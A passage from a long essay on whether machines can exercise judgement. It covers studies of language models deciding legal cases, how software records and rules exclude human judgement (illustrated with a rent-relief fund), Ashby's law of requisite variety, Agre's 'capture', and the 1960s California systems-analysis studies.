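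Smith gives the example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does, a trickster replaces the stick with his own, and the computer copies the file to that one. According to Smith, the computer cannot distinguish a particular stick from whatever fits the description "the stick in the slot".

A programmer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, and a person who was looking the other way would make the same mistake. Smith could answer that a serial number is just another description, whereas the person had a particular stick in mind and will care when she discovers the mistake. But AI agents can also notice that something is wrong, report it and redo the work. If judgement in Smith's sense affects behaviour, engineers can test for it and may eventually build a system that passes. Otherwise, a machine could do everything a good judge does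 and still lack judgement. The reviewer had a related difficulty, and could not tell when Smith was describing a definite mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's language model,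 Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs step by step, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

AI systems now do much of what people once said required judgement. In 1965 Dreyfus listed the harder kinds of theorem-proving among the activities that require intuition as well as calculation. The new proofs are strong evidence that AI systems can pick out promising ideas from a vast number of possibilities, since no computer could try every line of argument. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems can weigh values or reject a badly chosen question, because mathematicians had posed these conjectures long before and software could check the answers.

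### Language models as judges

Court cases test judgement where no software can certify the answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the language model GPT-5 an invented case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 US federal judges. Gary Rodgers has crashed his car and badly injured his friend Beatrice Parker. The court values her pain and suffering, and similar losses, at 750,000 dollars. Kansas limits such damages to 250,000 dollars and Nebraska has no limit, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

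The experiment varied three things:

- **The court.** A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived.
- **The places.** The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
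- **The people.** Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic character, for example a paramedic rather than a drug dealer.

These combine into eight versions of the case. Each judge received one version, with both sides' arguments and the relevant legal texts, and had 50 minutes to decide.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges chose it 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, and only older models did slightly worse than the judges.

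Posner and Saran warn that a judge who gave the "wrong" answer may not have made a mistake. South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion, and legal realists hold that judges depart from the letter of the law for moral and practical reasons. A judge practising Aristotle's equity would count as wrong in the experiment. But this defence is limited, because Wyoming's rule left little room for discretion, and judges pursuing justice might be expected to lean towards the more deserving party, which the judges in the experiment did not do.

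An earlier experiment supports the defence better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave an older model, GPT-4o, an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges had also decided. The judges were more lenient towards a sympathetic defendant, while the model followed precedent, as law students had done. Posner later asked a lecture audience whether they would want law students to be judges (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). The judges' leniency could have been equity, but it could also have been bias, because the law treated the defendant's personal qualities as irrelevant.

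Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested more directly whether models can take circumstances into account. They collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, and lawyers wrote up three judgments for each: the court's own decision, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. A model received the evidence, the possible statutes and comparable precedents, and had to produce a charge, an outcome and a sentence. The researchers then calculated which of the three judgments its outcome and sentence most resembled.

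The final test used 128 of the cases. GPT-5.6's answer was closest to the court's decision in 120 of them, and seven of its eight misses were closest to the rigid judgment. The four commercial models missed 53 times in total, 39 of them toward the rigid judgment. Three models that anyone can download tended to miss toward the unsupported judgment instead. The weakest of these, Gemma 4 31B, was closest to the court's decision in only 44 cases and to the unsupported judgment in 58.

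Tu and colleagues also gave another of the downloadable models a procedure for establishing the facts and lessons about how courts had treated similar circumstances. It then came closest to the court in 109 cases, up from 70. Without the lessons, its errors shifted towards the rigid judgment. A model can apparently learn from earlier cases some of what Aristotle meant by equity.

Agreement with a court is an imperfect measure, because the court may have been wrong. Recordings of these cases were also public, so a model's training data might have included some of the cases, even though the researchers changed the names and hid the outcomes.

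Models with high scores can also give unstable answers. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put the same legal disputes to models repeatedly, and some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions. Those models, including GPT-4o, are now old. But Stein et al. (2026) still considered language models unfit for use in judges' chambers, partly because experiments in using them to interpret legal texts had produced brittle and often arbitrary results. Human judges are not very consistent either, if 52 per cent is typical of them.

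There is less evidence on whether machines can reject the question they are given. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes an experiment in which a language model answered judges' questions from a case about TikTok. On one question, the model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge pressed him. But the experiment exposed a weakness when a question contained a made-up court ruling, where a good lawyer would tell the judge that no such ruling existed.

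### What remains of the claim that machines cannot judge

The claim that computers cannot judge is hard to defend as a claim about performance if judging means applying rules, skilled perception or finding what is relevant in the material a system receives. It is more plausible if judging means noticing that a question is the wrong one. Weighing values is harder to assess because there is no set of correct answers to check against. A language model can set out the cases for the hospice and the music school and then recommend one. A defender of machines may say that the councillor does no more than this. A critic may reply that voters chose her to make the decision, but that concerns her authority, not the model's ability.

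The claim may instead be that machines have no stake in the outcome. A doctor checks the label again because misjudging a dose could kill a patient and trouble her for years. Software that scores loans loses nothing when a borrower defaults. Yet a stake can also distort judgement, which is why a judge who owns shares in a company before her is supposed to withdraw. Smith required something closer to a commitment to getting things right, which a person can have without caring who wins.

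Training can produce much of the behaviour that goes with such a commitment, including checking work and admitting errors, but this does not settle whether the machine cares. David Chapman, a writer on AI and philosophy who commented on the Drossbucket review, thinks AI systems do not care about the world at all. He also thinks nobody clearly understands what caring about it would involve, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove him wrong.

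A last possible difference between people and machines is that machines cannot answer for what they decide. To answer for a decision, a person gives her reasons, listens to objections and accepts the consequences. Posner doubts that language models can even give their reasons, because the reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced its decision. He thinks there is a similar gap between how human judges reach their rulings and how they justify them, so the gap does not clearly distinguish models from judges.

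People and machines differ more sharply in the consequences they face. A judge who rules foolishly may lose her reputation or feel ashamed. A company can retrain or withdraw a model, but the model has no reputation of its own to protect. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1972 that nobody was any longer responsible for "what the machine says". Some courts now insist that a person remain responsible. Judge Edith Jones of a US federal appeals court wrote in an opinion that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (Legal Tech Monitor, *In opinion footnote 5th Circuit calls out trial judges AI use*, 2026).

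Legislators could, for instance, make the company that runs a model liable for its rulings, so that somebody would answer for each decision even though no person had made it. Posner would still keep people for close cases, where the law could go either way, because he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

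## How a system makes a judgement impossible to express

Robert Boguslaw trained specialists at the System Development Corporation before he wrote *The New Utopians* (1965). He compared the designers of large computer systems with classical utopian writers, who planned whole societies on paper and assumed that people would fit in. The old utopias were at least about people, but *Ultima Laputa* (McLuhan and Nevitt, 1972) quotes his complaint that the new designers sought "decreases in the number and in the scope of responsibility of human beings".

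Boguslaw described four approaches to designing a system. An ambulance service could use any of them:

- A **formalist** designer builds a model of every situation that might arise and works out the response to each. The ambulance service gets a table of all possible calls, with the vehicle to send.
- A **heuristic** designer supplies principles that should also help in situations nobody foresaw, such as "send the nearest crew unless that leaves a district without cover".
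- An **operating-unit** designer starts with people or machines of known ability and builds the system from them. The service hires experienced dispatchers and gives them radios.
- An **ad hoc** designer starts with whatever exists now and changes it piece by piece, perhaps by fixing whatever went wrong last week.

The formalist approach leaves the least to the people on duty and requires the most foresight from the designer. Hoos quotes Boguslaw's conditions for a complete mathematical model of a real system. The designer must have correctly predicted the range of situations in which the system may have to act and the states the system may be in. For the ambulance service, a flood that closes three bridges is a situation, and a crew with a dead radio is a state of the system. There must also be a mathematical technique that can solve the resulting model.

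Hoos thought that engineers could meet these conditions for missiles and rockets, but not for social problems, where many of the variables cannot be measured and some may be impossible to identify. She overestimated what military engineers could do. *(Still) striving for utopia* (Mills, 1999) describes a British air-defence system that was meant to detect every situation requiring action. It needed too many rules, so its builders abandoned it and later put a much simpler version into service.

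Boguslaw also concluded that whoever decides what a system will distinguish has great power over the people who depend on it, and needs neither a nightstick nor a gun to use it. If the ambulance software has no entry for a caller who cannot speak, dispatchers will tend to treat silent calls as pranks or wrong numbers, although nobody has ordered them to ignore people who are choking. The person with this power may not be the designer, since a client often decides what goes on the screen.

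### Situations, records and actions

A little mathematics makes the argument exact. Let S be the set of situations that might arise, R the set of records the system can hold, and A the action set. The representation works as a function f, which gives each situation s a record f(s). The rule is a function g, which gives each record an action. In situation s, the system therefore chooses g(f(s)). Two things follow:

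- If f(s) = f(t), then g(f(s)) = g(f(t)). Situations with the same record get the same action, however much they differ in other ways.
- g(f(s)) always belongs to A. The system never chooses an action from outside the action set.

This holds whether g is a written rule, a statistical score or a neural network. A system that chose at random could treat two situations with the same record differently, but only by chance.

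Suppose a person knows everything relevant about the situation s and would choose the action J(s). A rule can reproduce her judgement in every situation only if every action she would choose is in A and she never wants different actions for situations that share a record. If either condition fails, improving the rule cannot fully correct for this.

Suppose a city has a fund that helps tenants who are behind with their rent, and ten yes/no facts matter to a good decision. They include whether the household has a low income, owes more than two months' rent, has children or has an eviction date, and whether anyone in it is seriously ill or about to start a job. The city's form records only the first three, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible records. The other seven facts can combine in 2^7 = 128 ways, so each record covers 128 different situations.

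Ms Ortiz and Mr Hale both have low incomes, owe three months' rent and have no children. Ortiz starts a job on Monday, and her landlord is happy to wait. Hale is on dialysis and will be evicted on Friday. The city's form asks only about income, rent owed and children, and the city pays only when all three answers are yes, so the software refuses both of them. If the city changed the rule to include applicants without children, the software would pay both. No rule that uses this form can pay Hale and refuse Ortiz, because they give the same answers.

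With two actions, pay and refuse, there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules for the eight records. Someone who could see all ten facts would have 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of those would be absurd, such as paying only people who don't need the money, but the system also cannot express many of the sensible ones.

The loss can be measured by counting the situations in which the software's decision differs from a caseworker's. Suppose an experienced caseworker who knew all ten facts would pay in 50 of the 128 situations covered by the record that Ortiz and Hale share. The software must treat all 128 alike. Its decision differs from hers in 50 situations if it refuses them all and in 78 if it pays them all, so no rule can do better than 50. Now suppose the city adds a question about eviction dates, which splits the record into two records of 64 situations each, and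 the caseworker would pay in 46 of the situations with an eviction date and 4 of those without. A rule that pays only when there is a date differs from her judgement in 18 + 4 = 22 situations, less than half as many as before.

These figures count situations, not people. If almost everyone who gives these three answers is in Hale's position, a rule that pays them all will seldom be wrong, and a short form with well-chosen questions may be good enough. The calculation also assumes that the caseworker is always right. It establishes a limit on how closely the software can match her decisions, but not whether it should match them.

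### Five routes of exclusion

The most direct way for a system to lose a judgement is to have no category for it. Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* describes a false alarm on 5 October 1960 at NORAD, the joint air-defence command of the United States and Canada. NORAD's warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. The people who wrote the specification had overlooked the moon, so moonrise and an attack produced the same record. The 99.9 per cent presumably took into account only the explanations the designers had allowed for. Averaging can also remove a category. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly earnings evenly across the year and so lost track of when they had worked.

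A **missing action** can stop a caseworker from expressing her judgement even when the record of the case is perfect. A caseworker at the rent fund might know that Hale's landlord would cancel the eviction in return for one month's rent. If the software offers only full payment or refusal, she has to choose between spending too much and letting him lose his home. If she picks "pay" as the closest option, anyone who later studies the records will conclude that she thought he needed the full amount.

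A **fixed objective** can exclude a consideration that the system does record. Suppose the fund can't help everyone, so its software ranks applicants by the number of evictions prevented per dollar. The form now includes a question about illness, and Hale answers yes. His answer doesn't affect his rank, because the objective counts his eviction the same as anyone else's. This can happen even if the programmer made no mistakes. A mathematical proof of a program's correctness cannot show that its specification describes what people wanted. Borning points out that such a proof shows only that the program matches its specification, and he suggests calling it a proof of "relative consistency" instead.

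People can also have too little time to make a judgement. At 1.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, the displays showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of an attack. This and other circumstances made them doubt the warning, and they cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds.

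Engineers traced the fault to a single chip. To check that the communications link was working, the system constantly sent messages in the form of an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it replaced the zero with random numbers. A broken chip and a real attack therefore looked the same on the displays at Strategic Air Command. The officers could tell them apart because they had other sources of information and a few minutes to use them. Borning warned that a policy of launching missiles on warning of an attack would leave officers very little time to do this, however good their judgement was.

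Finally, a person may have **no authority** to depart from the output. The rent fund's software might include an override button that only a manager can use. The caseworker has the facts, the time and a suitable action on her screen, but a manager who has never spoken to Hale has to make the judgement. This is the easiest of the five routes to open, since it may need only a change to her login permissions.

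Changing one part of a system is often not enough to let people express a judgement through it. A new question about eviction dates helps nobody until someone changes the rule to use the answer, and the new rule might require an action that the software doesn't offer.

### Judgements that the system blocks, ignores or penalises

Sometimes a caseworker cannot enter her judgement at all, like the SAGE operators whose consoles accepted only the entries that designers had provided. This is frustrating, but at least she knows about the problem and can complain, for example, that there is no button for a partial payment.

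In other cases the caseworker can enter her judgement but it has no effect on the decision. She might record that Hale is on dialysis in a notes box that no rule uses and no colleague reads, like the covering letter that the bank scanned into its file. This is harder to notice because the software accepts the note, so she may assume that it counted. The city could check whether the note has any effect by running the same application with and without it. Even if it has none, the note may still be useful later, for example to a court.

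A system can also let the caseworker's judgement take effect but penalise her for using it. Suppose the fund expects caseworkers to finish 30 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 16 minutes, and each override requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes. Each override then puts her more than one application behind, and her manager may also count it as an error when assessing her work. The software lets her override any decision she disagrees with, but she will probably do so only in the worst cases. If caseworkers override 1 per cent of decisions, it is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether they agree with the other 99 per cent or were deterred from objecting.

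### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a more general limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby studied regulators, which keep something steady while conditions around it change. The thermostat of a water bath, for example, can keep the water at one temperature only by changing what it does, heating more when the room is cold and less when it is warm.

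He explained the limit with a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D chooses a row of the table below. R sees the choice and then picks a column. R wins if the letter where the row and column meet is *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. If R can use only α and β, D can force R to lose by choosing row 3. If R can use only α, D's choice of row determines the result.

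The proof depends on one feature of this table, which is that no letter appears twice in the same column. Suppose that this is true of a larger table with r rows and c columns, and that R wants to get the same outcome as often as possible. Having obtained it once from a column, R cannot obtain it again there and must use a new column for the next row. After c rows R has run out of columns and has to accept a different outcome. So there must be at least r/c different outcomes across all the rows. Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

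variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety". The law follows from how letters can be arranged in a table, so no invention can overturn it.

In the rent fund, the disturbances are the 1,024 situations, and the outcome the city wants is that everyone keeps their home. If no action had the same effect in any two situations, two actions would leave at least 1,024/2 = 512 different outcomes, most of them bad. More actions would help, but the software can use at most eight different ones because it has only eight records, whereas R in the game sees exactly what D has done. Even with a hundred actions available, there would be at least 1,024/8 = 128 outcomes. Ashby made the same point when he wrote that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a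 channel of communication.

But in real life one action often works in many situations. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler is expecting one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A will accept sherry or wine, Mrs B insists on gin or brandy, and Mr C likes only sherry, brandy and red wine. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two of these drinks, because sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B. Ashby extended the law to cover such repetition. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls from r/c to r/(k × c). If paying and refusing each had the same result in 512 of the 1,024 situations, the minimum would be 1,024/(512 × 2) = 1, and two actions might be enough.

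People often quote the law in a stronger form, that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, rejects this as a general rule, citing a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, making more random movements or fewer. A critic of a system therefore has to point to situations that need different treatment but have the same record, as Ortiz's and Hale's do. Showing that life is complicated and the form is short isn't enough.

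### Reorganising work so that computers can record it

Ashby's regulator has to respond to whatever disturbances occur, but an organisation can also change what people do until it fits the records. Philip Agre, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this "capture". *Surveillance and capture* (1994) contrasts it with surveillance, the more familiar worry about privacy, which draws on experience of secret police. Capture comes from the ordinary practice of computing, in which people systematically reorganise activities so that computers can track them.

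Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divides the process into five stages, with a library as one of his examples:

1. **Analysis.** A systems analyst studies the work and reduces it to basic elements. In the library these might be patrons, books, and the actions of checking out a book, returning it and declaring it missing.
2. **Articulation.** The analyst writes a grammar, meaning a set of rules that generates every permitted sequence of actions. A patron may check a book out and then return it, but cannot return a book that nobody has checked out.
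3. **Imposition.** The organisation gets people to follow the grammar. The library installs a theft detector and posts a guard near the door, so that patrons cannot leave with a book they have not checked out.
4. **Instrumentation.** The organisation installs the means of recording each step. Librarians put bar codes on the books and scan them.
5. **Elaboration.** The records accumulate, and the organisation finds other uses for them, such as marketing, giving advice or evaluating staff.

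The functions f and g treat the situations as fixed and the record as an incomplete picture of them, but imposition also reduces the number of situations that occur. Before the library had a computer, a reader might have passed a book on to a colleague and told the librarian afterwards. If the new grammar has no step for this, readers must stop doing it or hide it. After a few years, an analyst who checked the system against current practice might find little missing, partly because the library has discouraged practices the system cannot record.

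Elaboration explains how the rent fund's manager came to count overrides. Once the software records overrides for one purpose, such as checking payments, using them to assess caseworkers takes almost no extra work.

Agre thought capture could fail. Workers may resist it, use the system superficially, or lose so much time entering data that their work suffers. He gives the example of software that records the reasons behind engineers' designs. Making engineers split their reasoning into very small units makes the records easier to search but slows down the designing. In his view, a system that imposes more structure can do more but also burdens its users more. His account reconstructs what systems analysts do and illustrates it with examples. It contains no measurements, so it does not establish how often workers give up a practice or continue it out of sight.

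Some insensitivity to circumstances is also useful. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman analysed people's exchanges with a machine that was supposed to guide them through its operation, as if the exchanges were conversations. She concluded that the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances was "a central design resource, and a fundamental limitation". A cash dispenser, for example, can serve thousands of strangers because it ignores nearly everything about them, and for the same reason it can't help a customer whose son is standing behind her and pressing her to withdraw her savings.

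### What software adds to paper forms and statutes

A defender of automation can object that none of this requires a computer. Paper forms have boxes too, and a statute that sets the pension age at 66 treats everyone aged 65 alike. Agre's examples include double-entry bookkeeping, which imposed a grammar on the handling of money centuries before computers.

The objection is correct about missing categories and fixed objectives. A paper form with three yes-or-no questions also has only eight possible records, and clerks who follow a written rule exactly will treat Ortiz and Hale alike. But Hale can write "eviction on Friday" in the margin or staple a letter from the hospital to the back, and a clerk who reads it can put the application on top of the pile or walk down the corridor to ask someone. The clerk can therefore distinguish many more possible records than the eight in the official procedure.

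Software can close off these possibilities because it controls the steps. Agre observes that when people work entirely through a computer, the grammar of permitted actions corresponds directly to the commands they can give. If a rule against partial payments exists only on paper, a clerk might break it and then defend her decision. The rent fund's software has no command for a partial payment, so she cannot make one.

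A statute also leaves its words for somebody to interpret later. The judge in Aristotle's example could ask whether the lawmaker had meant to include iron rings. Programmers have to settle such questions when they write the code, and their answer applies to every case until someone changes it. They may not realise they have made a choice. A law might grant help to people "living alone", for instance, and a programmer might implement this as "no other adult registered at the address". A widow whose adult son moved out last week but is still registered there would fail the test, although a clerk would probably have seen that she lives alone.

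The clerk's freedom also has drawbacks. The clerk who moves Hale's application to the top of the pile may do the same for her cousin, or ignore notes from people whose surnames she dislikes. If the software has no field for surnames, they cannot affect its decisions, at least not directly. When the city discovers a bad rule, it can correct the software for every applicant overnight, while a new instruction to two hundred clerks may take months to change what they do. Enforcing rules through software therefore removes both good and bad exceptions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how clerks were using their freedom, which cannot be determined from the mathematics.

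### What free text changes

A different objection is that language models seem to have solved the old problem of the short form, if people can explain their circumstances in ordinary sentences and a computer can use what they write.

Suppose the rent fund replaces its form with a letter and has a language model decide each application. Hale writes that he will be evicted on Friday and that his dialysis machine is in the flat. He and Ortiz now have different records, so the system can treat them differently. The city did not have to anticipate home dialysis, because the model can connect losing a flat with interrupted treatment. In the 1980s, Borning could write that computer systems, including AI, lacked common sense and typically gave no sign when a situation exceeded their limits. A current language model can often flag a case as unusual, and can request more information if the city allows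 it.

How much this helps depends on what happens to the letter next, because a series of steps can distinguish no more situations than the step that distinguishes the fewest. Many organisations will be tempted to use a language model to fill in the old form, because their other software needs it. If the model turns Hale's letter into three yes/no answers and an older program makes the decision from those, there are still only eight possible records. If the model rates each letter from 1 to 10 and the program uses nothing else, there are only ten.

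A letter also contains only what its author chooses to include. Ortiz may leave out the job that starts on Monday, and an applicant who writes poorly or doesn't realise his illness matters may leave out the fact that would have helped him. A form at least asks everyone the same questions. With free text, two people in identical situations can write different letters and get different decisions, which is the reverse of the form's problem.

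Using a language model does not in itself add the missing action. The model may generate a recommendation to pay one month's rent and telephone the landlord, but if the payment software accepts only "pay" or "refuse", a person or program has to convert the recommendation into one of those. The city could connect the model to tools for paying any amount or emailing the landlord, but it could also give its caseworkers those options without a language model.

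The city can give a language model an objective such as "prevent serious hardship", which would be too vague for a formula. The model can then take account of dialysis even though nobody has put a value on it. But someone still writes the objective, and an applicant who thinks the fund should protect communities as well as individuals can't change it by writing a letter. The vagueness also hides the choice of weights, because the city has to infer how much illness counts compared with children from the model's decisions instead of looking it up in a formula.

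Free text does not give the caseworker more authority. If only her manager may depart from the output, she still may not do so when the output is a well-written paragraph. The model may give her more time by summarising a long file in seconds, unless the city responds by doubling the number of applications she must handle.

Agre also considered systems that skip capture and guess what people are doing from rough cues. One such system used a camera to watch people walk past a display, and treated a glance as a sign of interest in the topic on the screen. Bad guesses did little harm, but people who realised that their head movements controlled the display wanted clearer prompts and wanted to know which movements counted. Agre expected such unreliable cues to become a problem as soon as a system's choices mattered to its users.

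A rent fund's choices matter a great deal, so applicants would want to know what affects the model's decisions. Tenants' groups would compare successful letters and hand out templates. If letters that mentioned medical equipment did well, more applicants would mention it. The city would probably respond by asking for a doctor's certificate, and then add a tick box for applicants who had one.

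## Systems analysis applied to social problems and war

California ran the first large test of systems analysis outside engineering and defence. Much of the state's industry depended on US military orders for large missiles. When the military reduced those orders in 1963 and 1964, the state government responded by hiring aerospace companies to study the state's own problems. Hoos recalls Governor Edmund Brown suggesting that the skills for putting a man on the moon might also help Dad get to work on time.

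*Diversification Into Civilian Public Sector Markets* (Weidenbaum, 1969) describes four contracts of 100,000 dollars each. Lockheed had to design a statewide information system and plan how to introduce it. North American Aviation had to set out what a systems approach to basic transport problems would involve. Aerojet-General had one contract on waste management and another on crime, for which it had to recommend a programme of prevention and control. A study of the welfare system followed, with a deadline of nine months. One executive said that building a system to warn an army of germ warfare was "basically no different from creating a system to control juvenile delinquency".

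Lockheed delivered its report in July 1965, after six months. It proposed a central clearinghouse and index that would cross-reference the data held by different parts of government. The governor's administration asked for 571,653 dollars to begin, and promised lower costs, higher revenues, and better and new services. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (1966), which advises legislators on the budget, postponed its recommendation until it received more information.

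All four studies recommended further programmes costing at least a million dollars a year. By April 1969 the state had carried out none of them, although it had obtained about a million dollars of federal money for five more systems studies. Weidenbaum reports mixed verdicts on the original studies. The analyst John Gilmore called them successful, and a state official was pleased that they had drawn industry's attention to California's problems, but neither verdict is evidence that they reduced crime or traffic.

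### What Hoos observed

Supported by a NASA grant, Ida Hoos of the University of California, Berkeley, followed the California studies. She concluded that the engineers had overlooked important variables, included irrelevant ones and produced models that would be of little use for planning. For example, a transport team could count miles of motorway, but the state also had to decide how much parkland to give up for the roads.

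She blamed part of this on the companies' choice of staff. Engineers acquired titles such as "demography specialist" in fields they knew, at best, from a few undergraduate courses. The companies hired recognised experts as consultants, but the final reports seldom reflected their advice. Many recommendations were common sense that the engineers could have offered on the first day, and the analysis added no support for them. Teams did better when they knew part of the subject, as the sanitary engineers did in the waste study.

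Hoos also thought that engineers and social workers understood data differently. Engineers designing welfare records treated data as material to store and retrieve quickly, so they tended to collect everything in case it became useful. Social workers saw each file as representing a family, and might do their best work by helping that family leave the welfare system, after which there would be nothing to record. The engineers often failed to distinguish records about individuals from statistics about groups. A planner can use a survey to find out how many families need childcare, but an engineer who misses this distinction may build a file on every family.

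The studies were politically useful whatever their merit. In a later paper, *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, Hoos (1968) pointed out that Brown wanted to improve his own image as well as the state's economy. An official who commissioned a study looked concerned and could put off a difficult decision. If he liked the results, he could take the credit, and if he didn't, he could give them to a handpicked committee that would bury them. Other analysts had little reason to object, because they hoped for contracts of their own.

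Hoos was close enough to see how the teams worked, but she rarely says which company omitted which variable, so a reader cannot check most of her charges. Weidenbaum reports similar complaints about incomplete data and political naivety, though some of these may have come from Hoos herself. There was also no comparison group, and California's own officials might have produced a disappointing report too if given six months and 100,000 dollars to deal with crime.

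The blog post *Systems management and the War on Poverty* summarises research by the historian David Jardini on President Johnson's anti-poverty programmes. Early guidance encouraged residents to protest against local plans or propose changes to them. Johnson's administration disliked the resulting activism and brought in the Pentagon's budgeting system partly to regain control. On Jardini's account, officials used the method's central direction to limit how far poor people could argue about the programmes' aims.

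### Putting a price on values

Hoos reports that one of the engineers on the crime study said people in a society with comprehensive electronic surveillance would have to put a price on their values and fight to have them included in the system, or the system would not account for them. Hoos added that people might find electrodes in their vitamin pills if catching criminals were the main objective.

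Suppose a town of 50,000 people wants fewer burglaries. Recording everyone's telephone calls would cost 2 million dollars a year, and better street lighting would prevent just as many burglaries for 3 million. An analyst who considers only the cost per burglary prevented will recommend recording the calls. But if residents value the privacy of their calls at more than 20 dollars a year each, the lighting is better. The engineer was right that a value left out of this calculation counts as zero. Some residents may refuse to name a price, as with the bridge's route, and an analyst may then enter zero for them too.

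Analysts can also include a value without pricing it. In *On Large Models of Systems*, C. West Churchman (1966) explains that a model can maximise one quantity subject to constraints, which are conditions every solution must meet. The town could forbid recording without a warrant, and the analyst would then compare only the options that obey this rule. Churchman adds that analysts can work out how much a constraint costs. Here the ban costs 1 million dollars a year, the difference between lighting and recording. Residents can decide that the ban is worth that much without saying what privacy is worth to them. But they must still think of the ban in advance and have enough power to get it into the model.

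### Churchman's circle

Churchman, a philosopher who had helped write an early textbook of operations research, dismissed the complaint that numbers cannot describe human values. He wrote that people put numbers on values all the time, in dollars, houses or deaths. His own objection was about the facts that go into a model.

Churchman gave the example of an analyst who wants to know what an activity costs. The analyst can look up what the organisation paid last year, but if managers ran the activity badly, that figure is too high. To find what it would cost if done properly, the analyst must know how the activity should fit with everything else the organisation does. Similarly, someone modelling a branch bank might record its customers and staff and calculate the best way to run it, but would not discover that the financial system could do without cheques, or perhaps without the branch. Analysts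 therefore need the right information to build a model of the whole system, but cannot tell which information is right until they have that model.

Churchman thought that Lockheed's information study had skipped this step. Lockheed had proposed a place to start without considering whether California needed a Department of Motor Vehicles or educational records. A practical analyst would defend this by saying that he can begin with rough figures and correct them as he learns. Churchman replied that such people advise doing whatever is "feasible", which does not help anyone decide what to do. His reply is weaker than his original argument. Scientists also begin with imperfect measurements and improve them, and Hitch had defended analysts who revised their objectives in much the same way. Revision works well when mistakes show up soon and are easy to undo.

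### Rittel and Webber on planning problems

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, argued that mistakes in public planning are often slow to appear and expensive to undo. Both taught at Berkeley, where Rittel had been discussing the idea since the 1960s. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called planning problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as solving an equation or analysing a chemical compound.

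Rittel and Webber's main claim was that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. A planner who wants to reduce poverty might ask what causes low incomes. If the cause is a weak regional economy, she needs to study industry. If it is a lack of skills, she needs to study schools, and if poor health keeps people out of work, she needs to study clinics. Each explanation suggests a remedy. Systems analysts usually gather the facts about a problem before looking for solutions, but she can't do that because she needs some solutions in mind to know which facts to gather.

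Rittel and Webber listed nine other properties of wicked problems. Planners never finish a problem, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently. The consequences of a solution may continue for decades, so no final test is possible. A city can't build a motorway to see whether it works and then put the neighbourhood back. Hoos had made several of these points in 1968, when she wrote that nobody ever "solves" health or transport, and that the money available usually determines where an analysis stops.

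The argument rules out a final formulation, but planners can still prefer some formulations to others. Evidence could show, for example, that a planner who blamed poverty on the phases of the moon was wrong. Large problems also contain tame parts. Weidenbaum reports that the aerospace company McDonnell-Douglas used a computer to plan space at a group of colleges in St Louis. Without having to settle what education was for, its analysts found room for the same teaching in 100,000 fewer square feet and saved more than a fifth of a $133 million construction budget.

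Churchman's remedy was similar to Rittel and Webber's. Rittel and Webber wanted planning to be a process of argument, in which the people affected gradually form a picture of the problem as they criticise one another's proposals. Churchman wanted analysts to build opposing models. For Vietnam, he proposed that one team build a model in which American policy was correct and another build one in which it was mistaken, with both interpreting all the data. He complained that analysts already argued fiercely in private but hid their disagreements from the officials they advised.

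### Counting in Vietnam

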